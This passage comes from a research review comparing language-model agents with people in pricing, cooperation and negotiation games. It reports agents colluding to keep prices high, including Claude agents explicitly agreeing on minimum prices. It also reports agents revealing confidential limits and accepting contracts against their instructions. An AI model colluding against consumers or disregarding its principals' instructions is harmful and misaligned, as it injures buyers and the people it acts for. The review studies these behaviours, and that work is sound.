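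The evidence that sellers punish price cuts is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. When a rival's price fell by 0.10, a seller charged about 0.010 less in the next round with the profit prompt, but only 0.002 less with the undercutting prompt. With the profit prompt, about half of any change in a seller's own price also carried over to the next round. They describe these results as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that is steeper under the profit prompt.

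Reactions this small would not deter a seller from cutting its price. Suppose a seller makes the cut in the table, from 1.925 to 1.66, and returns to 1.925 a round later. It gains about 0.075. Taken literally, the estimates for the profit prompt imply that its rival would lower its price by about 0.03 and then raise it again, which would cost the first seller about 0.03 in total, so the cut would still be profitable. A seller maximizing only its next-round profit would react more strongly, since its best price falls by roughly 0.04 when its rival's falls by 0.10. However, the estimates average over ordinary price movements, and a large cut might provoke a harsher response. Testing this would require forcing a seller to make a large cut, as Tran and Yu did with their small Qwen models.

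A replication in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* also weakens the evidence for a link between punishment and high prices. It used the same market and prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit prompt and 29 percent with the undercutting prompt. Yet the sellers reacted to each other about twice as strongly under the undercutting prompt, where prices were lower.

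### Newer models and other markets

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit 0.272, for a collusion index of 0.43. These prices hurt consumers, but the sellers earned less than they could have. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 in every round would have earned 0.325 each, so some of the GPT-5.2 sellers must have charged so much that they reduced their own profit, or charged different prices from each other.

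Other models vary widely in how much they collude. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) turned the pricing game into a standard test of collusiveness. GPT-4o scored 0.71, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.42, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.14 and GPT-5 0.04. These scores are on the test's own scale, so they can't be compared directly with a collusion index. They suggest that newer models collude less, though GPT-5.2, which came after GPT-5, still charged high prices in the original game.

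The effect doesn't depend on logit demand. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, used a simpler market in which the competitive price is 6 and the joint-monopoly price is 8. They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, and found prices above the competitive level even when the sellers couldn't communicate. The results differed between English and Portuguese prompts.

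Bichler and colleagues tested a market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Standard theory predicts prices close to cost in such a market, but consumers kept only 15 percent of the total gains from trade when the sellers had the same kind of setup as in the GPT-4 experiment. With the summary-based setup described earlier, consumers kept 95 percent.

Further experiments in the logit market changed one feature at a time. The price-based index fell by roughly half when the rival's price was hidden, and also when a summary replaced the round-by-round history. Combining both changes with less frequent decisions and a range of possible prices brought the index down to 0.13. Shortening the history made no difference. High prices thus seem to depend on sellers being able to follow each other's prices in detail.

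In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing experiment with three to eight Claude agents. They all paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. That agreement makes this an ordinary cartel rather than tacit collusion.

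When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Whether it is collusion depends on how far above cost the agents priced, since identical sellers with identical costs would also match at the competitive price.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) studied this in a Cournot market with several goods, where firms choose how much of each good to produce and the total quantity of a good determines its price. The language-model agents came to monopolize particular goods without any instruction to collude.

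Two firms can earn more by dividing markets than by competing in them. Suppose there are two goods that cost nothing to make, and each sells at a price of 12 minus the total quantity produced. If both firms sell both goods, each firm produces 4 units of each good and earns 16 per good, or 32 in total. If each firm takes one good for itself, it produces 6 units and earns 36. Either firm could earn another 9 by entering the other's market, so the division isn't an equilibrium of a single round. It also requires the firms to do different things, which is often difficult for copies of a model that start from identical positions.

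Copies of the same model can come to behave differently once their histories differ. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms all ran GPT-4, but they behaved differently and had different market shares. Average prices were 12 to 32 percent above the equilibrium level, mainly because the largest firms held back production. The smaller firms benefited from the high prices as well.

### Coordination or poor exploration?

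High prices don't prove that sellers are coordinating. A seller that has never properly tested lower prices may not know it could earn more by charging less. Economists have argued about this since the Q-learning experiments. As Lee summarizes the dispute, Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that too little exploration can produce results that look like collusion. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that prices depend on whether a program also learns what it would have earned at the prices it didn't choose.

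*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) tested the punishment explanation by forcing one learning program to cut its price for a single round and averaging the responses over 80 simulations. The programs seemed to return to their usual price after the cut without following a truly collusive strategy. A gradual return to high prices can look like the end of a punishment even if there was none.

Some simple programs keep prices high against copies of themselves but not against most other programs. Bichler and colleagues tested one called UCB, which favors prices that have earned high profits or that it has rarely tried. Its only feedback is its own profits. In the winner-takes-all market, two copies of UCB were still near the highest permitted price after ten million rounds. Against five of the six other learning programs, UCB reached competitive prices. UCB doesn't model its rivals, so the threat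 of retaliation can't explain the difference.

Language models may also explore too little. *EconEvals* found this in early models, and Lee's Gemini sellers, which kept their price at an unprofitable 3.00, are a clear case. Prices above the monopoly level in the GPT-4 experiment also look more like a mistake than successful collusion, because both sellers would have earned more at a lower price.

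The main contrary result comes from *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a paper by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues from the consultancy Keystone. It used the same market and the profit prompt, but tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, running each model eight times for 3,000 rounds instead of 300. Prices drifted down and generally settled at the competitive level. The o3-mini sellers reached that level within 500 to 700 rounds, while the GPT-4o sellers took longer and sometimes hadn't reached it by the end.

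If that is typical, a 300-round experiment may end while prices are still falling. But the study is small, and Keystone published it as a blog post that shows the market prices only in charts. GPT-4o also found the best price in only a third of its runs as a monopolist, so it would have failed the test that Fish and colleagues used to choose their model. The o3-mini result is more informative because that model always found the monopoly price, usually within 50 rounds.

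GPT-5.2's prices were still high after 250 rounds, although it is a much stronger model than o3-mini. This counts against Bagaria and colleagues' suggestion that smarter models adjust to the competitive price faster. Longer runs don't always bring prices down either. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, groups of three and four identical sellers settled only after 196 and 531 rounds, respectively, and groups of five had not settled after 1,000.

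Other evidence also suggests that poor exploration isn't the full explanation. GPT-4 was good at finding the best price when it had no competitor, and planting a sentence about price wars changed its prices without changing its information about demand. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* argues for deliberate tacit collusion on similar grounds, because its GPT-4 firms chose the most profitable level of investment 99.8 percent of the time. But a model can choose investment levels well and still fail to predict how several rivals will respond to a change in output, which is a harder problem.

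A forced price cut could distinguish the two explanations. If sellers are coordinating, rivals should respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. If sellers have explored too little, the cut should be profitable, and a seller that learns this should keep its price low. For the large language models in these experiments, the published evidence is mostly written plans and ordinary price movements, which fit either explanation.

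### How people price in the same position

People also keep prices high without an agreement, but mostly when there are only two of them. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran laboratory markets in which two to five sellers chose quantities, and found some collusion with two sellers but little with more. Lee cites their experiment as support for economic theory's long-standing prediction that collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows.

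High prices from two copies of GPT-4 are therefore not especially unusual by human standards, although the copies may charge them more reliably than people do. Larger groups, such as Lee's four Claude sellers, provide better evidence of an atypical outcome. In the winner-takes-all market of Bichler and colleagues, four copies of Gemini 3 Flash settled at the highest permitted price from round 74 onward and split the profit equally. Three copies, however, repeatedly undercut one another and then raised their prices again. Each market was run only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

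People and models also seem to respond differently to impatience. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should find it harder to keep prices high, and Feinberg and Husted (1993) found this in a laboratory experiment with people. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-4's undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the sellers mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

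## Do copies of one model cooperate more than people do?

In the prisoner's dilemma and in public goods games, copies of some models cooperate far more than people do, while copies of others hardly cooperate. How much they cooperate depends on the model, the game, the instructions and whether the players expect to meet again. In many of these groups the members behave alike, so almost everyone cooperates or almost nobody does.

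### How much people cooperate

People cooperate in roughly 37 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Affonso also cites figures for two related games. When people know which round of a repeated dilemma is the last, 10 to 20 percent usually still cooperate in that round. In public goods games, people contribute 37.7 percent of their endowment on average.

In a public goods game, each player receives an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by α and divides it equally among the *N* players. If the players contribute *C* in total, each of them earns

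e − c + αC/N.

With four players and a multiplier of 2, a player gets back only half of each point they contribute, so they always earn more by keeping it. Economists call this free-riding. But if all four players contribute everything, they double their points.

People contribute less as the game goes on. The human benchmark in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) is a contribution of 50 percent of the endowment in the first round and 15 percent in the tenth. For the prisoner's dilemma, the benchmark is the range of average cooperation rates across human studies, 20 to 50 percent.

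### Affonso's 25 models

Affonso published the widest survey of models in April 2026, with 51,906 trials. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten games, although the paper's overview labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. The games are four versions of the dilemma, three public goods games, and games about harvesting a shared resource, splitting a restaurant bill and avoiding a crowded bar.

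The rates also combine games against different opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played copies of themselves, each other, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only the fixed strategies, so the 71.5 percent includes no games between two Claudes. The self-play results for the sixteen appear only in charts, where most models cooperated at least as much with copies as with other models.

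Comparing the model's 71.5 percent with the human 37 percent is misleading because the human figure comes from one-shot games between people, while the model's comes from repeated games against simple programs, some of which always defect.

The round-by-round results are more informative. They cover the ten-round cooperation games, whose length the models knew.

| Model | Opponents | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
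|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed strategies | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed strategies | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed strategies | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | All kinds | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the last round as in the one before, although its opponent could no longer punish a defection. Its written reasoning still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit then. Affonso suggests that training may have led the model to value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't reason backward from the end of the game.

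Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. This fits an established theory of reputation, in which a player cooperates as long as doing so can still lead the other player to cooperate. GPT-5 Nano is an example of the last pattern, defection from the start.

These results suggest that two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 would probably keep cooperating, because both open by cooperating and Anthropic's frontier models cooperated fully with an opponent that always cooperated. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro might cooperate for nine rounds and then both defect in the tenth. With the payoffs from the earlier table, each would end up with 28 points instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating throughout.

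### Changes between generations

Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell with each generation. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 percent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent, an eightfold decline overall. The rate for the even smaller Nano models fell from 15.1 percent with GPT-4.1 to 1.5 percent with GPT-5. Affonso describes a 33-fold decline, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano.

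The figure for Google's small models rose instead, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Neither trend holds for the larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, up from 23.0 percent for GPT-5.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 percent of the time, down from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. These four played only fixed strategies, so it is safer to compare them with each other than with the small models. A company that replaces one model with its successor can't assume that its agents will cooperate at the same rate.

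### Copies playing copies

Bin Tareaf tested self-play in twelve small open-weight models. In the dilemma, two copies of a model played ten rounds with the payoffs in the earlier table, and most models played 30 such games. In the public goods game, four copies each received 20 points per round for ten rounds, and each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player.

| | Dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: round 1 | Public goods: round 10 |
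|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 20–50% | 50% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |

In the dilemma, copies of ten of the twelve models cooperated at least 73 percent of the time, which is above the human range. The other two models fell below it, as one cooperated 7 percent of the time and the other never did. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B differ mainly in size, yet one always defected and the other always cooperated.

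In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with complete data started close to the human level, but none finished close to it. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell in only one.

Models don't cooperate consistently across games. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the dilemma but always contributed its full endowment to the pot, while Qwen3-32B nearly always cooperated in the dilemma but ended up contributing nothing to the pot. A cooperation rate averaged over several games, such as Affonso's, can hide reversals like these.

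### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Early studies of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, found that they contributed much less than other models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a one-shot public goods game with four players and a doubled pot. Each model chose 100 times whether to contribute its whole endowment or keep it.

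| Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in many ways besides reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the reasoning of GPT-4o alone. Its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 percent when it worked through 15 steps before deciding. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

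The difference persisted when groups of four copies played ten rounds. GPT-4o groups kept contributing at very high rates, while the rate in o1 groups stayed near 20 percent. The o1 agents' reasoning seemed sensible for each agent, but it left every member with far fewer points. The o1 groups earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for the GPT-4o groups.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a game where players could reward and punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round to contribute or keep. Every round, each copy also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Punishing another player cost one token and took three from the target.

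In the human experiment that this design follows, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, far more than they usually do without sanctions. Copies of Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 and copies of GPT-4o 13.7, but copies of the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. Some models became more cooperative over time, some became less cooperative, some fluctuated, and some versions of o3-mini kept contributing about half the endowment. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model mostly gave rewards.

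Later results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. In Affonso's survey, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about equally often with and without extended thinking. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already an exception in Li and Shirado's data. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason at length.

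### Instructions and repeated play

Tewolde and colleagues told each of six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximize its own points. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the one-shot dilemmas, except in the public goods game, where it kept its endowment about 80 percent of the time.

That last result is almost the reverse of Li and Shirado's 96 percent for GPT-4o, even though both games returned half a point to the contributor for each point contributed. Tewolde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and told it to maximize its own points, and either instruction could account for the difference. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), telling agents to maximize their final earnings was enough to keep contributions near zero in a ten-round public goods game. Some prompts also include game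 theory, such as the one in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), which mentions that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium.

Agents instructed to be selfish can still cooperate when they play the same partners repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues measured payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Across every pairing of the six models, including self-play, the average rose from 0.07 in the one-shot games to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. When partners changed every round but agents could see each other's records, the average was only 0.23 to 0.32.

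People cooperate more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, but most of the small open models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) either cooperated at high rates in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also found a bias toward cooperation in repeated dilemmas. It had recent models write complete strategies instead of choosing moves one at a time, and 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt favored cooperation. Copies of a recent model may therefore defect on each other in a single encounter but cooperate in repeated ones, which is consistent with game theory.

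### Populations that change over generations

Small differences can also accumulate when agents learn from their predecessors. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using models that are now several generations old. Twelve copies of a model each wrote a strategy and then played a donor game. In each round, the donor in each pair gave up some of its resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from being generous only through its reputation.

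After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new copies replaced the others and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran five times per model, for ten generations each time.

On average, donations grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shrank with GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable increase. But Claude populations failed to develop cooperation in two of the five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 44 and 47 percent of its resources in those two runs, and 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three successful ones. With only five runs, this could be a coincidence, but Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population drifts into mutual defection if its initial donations fall below some threshold.

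Selection may not have caused the changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A model that tends to revise any strategy in one direction could produce the same trend even if the survivors were chosen at random. For this reason, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a condition without selection to its own experiment.

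### Is low variation the common factor?

If cooperation differs so much between models, the more general effect of running copies may be that they all behave similarly. Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance" because they often act the same where people would act in many different ways. One of its examples is the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents that could communicate all defected at once, drastically reducing their rewards.

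Anthropic doesn't report cooperation rates for this game, and it expects agents in the real world to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. Communication doesn't always lead to this outcome. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages and didn't know when the game would end cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time through all 15 rounds of a dilemma.

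One-shot games can't show how much the members of a population differ. Suppose every copy of a model cooperates with a probability of 37 percent. The number of cooperators in a random group of copies will have the same average and spread as in a random group from a population in which 37 percent of people always cooperate and the rest never do. Researchers have to observe the same players over many rounds to tell these cases apart.

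In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment originally run with people. Each player had a place in a network and chose one action per round, which applied to all its neighbors. The 625 players in a regular lattice had four neighbors each, while the 604 players in an uneven network had between 2 and 16. A control condition shuffled the neighbors every round.

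The researchers first tried nine open-weight models and chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation was closest to the human data. The similar averages are therefore partly a result of that choice, but the difference in spread is not. For each player, they calculated the share of rounds in which it cooperated. The standard deviations of these shares were:

| Network | People | Copies of Llama 4 |
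|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbors | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Lattice, shuffled neighbors | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven, fixed neighbors | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Uneven, shuffled neighbors | 0.209 | 0.089 |

Some of this spread is chance. If an agent cooperates independently with probability 0.29 in each of 50 rounds, its cooperation rate has a standard deviation of about 0.064. In a game of that length, lasting differences between the copies would explain little of a spread of 0.069. Varying the sampling temperature from agent to agent didn't widen the spread, and copies of Qwen3-32B also varied less than people did.

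The exception is the uneven network with fixed neighbors, where the copies varied almost as much as people. Some copies had eight times as many neighbors as others, so they were in quite different situations. This fits Anthropic's explanation that copies behave alike because they see the same things.

Payoffs in single-model groups also suggest low variation. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that in a restaurant-bill game, groups of GPT agents and groups of Claude agents earned almost exactly 2.00 per agent in each of ten rounds, and groups of Llama agents earned about 3.00. In a crowded-bar game, where players do best by choosing differently from one another, the payoffs of the GPT and Claude groups fluctuated from round to round.

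Contributions sometimes vary widely, though. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens, with a standard deviation of 8.2. It contributed at least 15 tokens in about a quarter of its decisions and 5 or fewer in more than two-thirds. Part of this variation reflects a decline over the 15 rounds. The Claude populations in the donor game show that separate groups of the same model can also reach very different levels of cooperation when agents respond to each other's behavior.

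When copies behave alike, a small change to the prompt can change how all of them behave. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order, with the game and wording otherwise unchanged, lowered cooperation between copies of Qwen3-14B by 58 percentage points. Copies of Qwen3-8B went from always cooperating to almost never cooperating when the prompt asked them to reason step by step.

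## Do identical negotiators agree faster and split more evenly than people?

Copies of a model with the same instructions usually reach a deal, as do people in comparable experiments. The copies take seconds instead of minutes to agree, but it is less clear that they need fewer offers. Their splits are often less even than people's, because many models favor one role, usually the buyer.

### The bargaining range and four measures

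Suppose a seller will accept no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000. Any price between these limits leaves both at least as well off as they would be with no deal. These prices form the bargaining range, and its $10,000 width is the surplus that the two sides divide. At a price *p*, the buyer's share of the surplus is (235,000 − *p*)/10,000, so each side gets half at the midpoint of $230,000.

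Four measures describe how a population negotiates: how often its agents reach a deal, how many rounds that takes, how far the price is from the midpoint, and how much the price varies when the same agents repeat the negotiation. Here are two invented populations that each negotiate over the house four times.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (thousands) | $225, $225, $226, $226 | $226, $230, $234, no deal |
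| Agreement rate | 100% | 75% |
| Average rounds to agreement | 3 | 8 |
| Average price | $225,500 | $230,000 |
| Average distance from midpoint | $4,500 | $2,667 |
| Standard deviation of price | $500 | $3,266 |

Population A agrees more often, faster and more consistently than Population B, but its buyers get 95 percent of the surplus. Population B's average price is exactly at the midpoint, although only one of its three deals is an equal split.

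The agreement rate can be hard to measure because software has to decide from the agents' messages whether they have agreed. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a small Llama 3.1 model seemed to reach a deal in 27 of 30 free-text negotiations. A check of the three failures showed that in two of them the agents had agreed but had left out the word ACCEPT or put it on the wrong line. Counting those two as deals raised the agreement rate from 90 to 97 percent.

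### People and models selling the same house

The house comes from a classroom exercise. In *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people negotiated over it for money. Both sides knew the $240,000 asking price and what similar homes had sold for, but each knew only its own limit. They earned no bonus if they failed to agree, and they forfeited their earnings if they revealed their limit.

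When people could talk, 97.2 percent of 178 negotiations ended in a deal, at an average price of $229,800. When they could only type numbers, 90.0 percent of 230 did, at almost the same average price. The standard deviation of prices was $3,100 with speech and $10,400 without it. Prices within the $10,000 range between the two sides' limits can't have a standard deviation above $5,000, so some people in the numbers-only format must have accepted prices beyond their own limit. The paper's counts imply that about 54 of the 173 spoken deals, or 31 percent, were at exactly $230,000.

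In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave the same exercise to four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times. The table shows the results for negotiations in ordinary language, with the buyer's share calculated from the median price.

| | Median price | Buyer's share | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 5.6 |
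| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 65% | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 100% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 100% | 5.3 |

Two of the models typically left the seller no better off than if it had kept the house. The buyers usually opened at $225,000, the seller's minimum. Sellers running three of the models often revealed that minimum early, against their instructions. With numbers only, the median prices were within $500 of those in the table.

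The bias that copies of a model share may change direction with the prompt, so it doesn't always favor buyers. When Shah and colleagues also varied each side's time pressure and alternatives to a deal, GPT-4.1 nano settled at a median of $235,000, the buyer's limit, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. o4-mini settled at $226,300 with a strong seller and $235,000 with a weak one, although a strong seller should get the higher price. For GPT-4.1 mini, the median was $232,500 in both cases when the prompt described the house and the neighborhood, and $225,000 when it didn't.

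### Agreement and speed

Language models take much less time to negotiate than people do. The people in the house experiment took 6.5 minutes on average when they talked and 9.5 when they typed numbers, whereas a round between two models takes seconds. Pairs of different models have this advantage too, so it doesn't come from being identical.

It is unclear whether copies also need fewer turns than people. Shah and colleagues' figures suggest that they don't. People took 5.6 turns, which is within the models' range. In the numbers-only format, people took 5.1 turns and the models 4.8 to 5.6. But the human data come from Heddaya and colleagues, who report 29.2 turns for that format, so the two papers must count turns differently. If 29.2 is the right figure to compare, people needed five to six times as many turns as the models.

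*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares models with a theoretical benchmark rather than with people. A seller that makes a product for 30 per unit negotiates with a buyer that resells it for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 240 times against a copy of itself.

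Copies of the same model agreed 98.9 percent of the time, and copies of each company's flagship model always did. The three flagships also reached a deal in all 1,440 negotiations with one another, so negotiators didn't have to be identical to agree. Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman (2021) in which people with private information also agreed at high rates and with little delay.

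A high agreement rate can include deals that an agent should have refused. In 36 percent of GPT-4o mini's negotiations, one side accepted a contract with a negative expected profit, although both sides were instructed in the prompt to reject such contracts. This never happened when a flagship negotiated with a copy of itself, and it happened only three times when different flagships negotiated with one another.

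The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. In theory, a buyer that makes the first offer proposes a quantity that reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. A seller that goes first makes an offer that suits a high-demand buyer, while a low-demand buyer counters and gets a deal in round two. The sellers in the experiment instead opened at about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand. The flagships took longer than the weakest group of models (3.25 rounds versus 2.75) but reached better contracts.

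The prompts also gave each agent a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81 percent of the same deal in round one. Across all settings, the models realized 95 percent of the possible surplus before discounting but only 66 percent after. The benchmark figure after discounting was 96 percent.

### Fair splits and shared biases

An equal split between two copies isn't strange in itself. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In theory, the responder should accept any positive amount, but *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes that people often reject unfair offers and that most consider an equal split fair.

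Early language models showed traces of the same norm. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the largest model nearly always accepted half or more of the money and rarely accepted a tenth or less. GPT-4 played closer to theory in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), and it sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning. GPT-4 didn't fully adapt when the researchers added a turn, which reversed the players' roles in the final ultimatum. Responders sometimes immediately accepted large sums even when the split was unfair, much as people reject fewer offers when the stakes are high.

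Theory itself predicts a nearly equal split when equally patient players take turns making offers. In Rubinstein's standard model, let *x* be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes and *y* the seller's share when the seller proposes. The buyer must offer the seller as much as it could get by waiting a round, which is δₛy, so x = 1 − δₛy. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ_b x. Together these give

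x = (1 − δₛ) / (1 − δ_b δₛ).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the buyer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent, when it proposes first. If the buyer's factor drops to 0.4, it gets 0.1/0.64, or about 16 percent, because it loses much more by waiting.

The copies in Liang and Xu's experiment split more evenly than this kind of theory predicts. Under their benchmark, which also accounts for the buyer's private information, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13 percent of the surplus, but the buyers got 40 percent. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller should get about 91 percent, but the buyers got 71 percent. All nine models split the surplus more evenly than the benchmark predicts. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done the same.

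Despite this pull toward the middle, the average split still depended heavily on the model.

| Buyer's share in self-play | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 91% | 67% | 53% |

The overall average of 53.5 percent combines models that favor sellers with models that favor buyers, so it doesn't show that individual models split evenly. The neutral share for the buyer is also below 50 percent, because two of the four patience settings favored the seller and only one favored the buyer. Averaged over those settings and both opening roles, Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer about 43 percent. By that standard, OpenAI's models were closer to neutral than Google's.

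In self-play, a lopsided split can't mean that one agent is the better negotiator. When Qwen3-Max negotiates with itself, the buyer gets 91 percent of the surplus. Two firms using it would come out even over time if they bought from each other as often as they sold, but a firm that only sold would do badly in nearly every deal. A model's average share across both roles is always 50 percent in self-play, so researchers have to report the buyer's and seller's shares separately to detect a bias.

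When different models negotiate, they differ in skill as well as bias. GPT-5.2 got a larger share than the weaker GPT-5 mini in both roles, and stronger agents also got better prices in Project Deal, an Anthropic marketplace experiment. Yet Qwen3-Max, a flagship, kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to the other two flagships. The seller had already been weak in self-play.

Some bargaining games give both players the same role. In one game from Affonso's survey, two players simultaneously demand a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, including 80 and 20. But two copies that always make the same demand can only share the full amount if each asks for 50. An equal split in this game might reflect a sense of fairness, or just a shared focal point.

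### Agreeing without bargaining well

Models agree so readily partly because they make conciliatory offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024. Players traded colored chips in groups of three, each made up only of people or only of copies of one model. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colors. Each player made three proposals, which either of the others could accept.

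With three colors, the GPT-4o groups achieved 62 percent of the largest possible gain from trade, and the human groups 59 percent. Gemini did worse, at 42 to 45 percent across versions of the game. Programs written specially for the game did best, at 74 to 80 percent, even though their aggressive proposals often failed.

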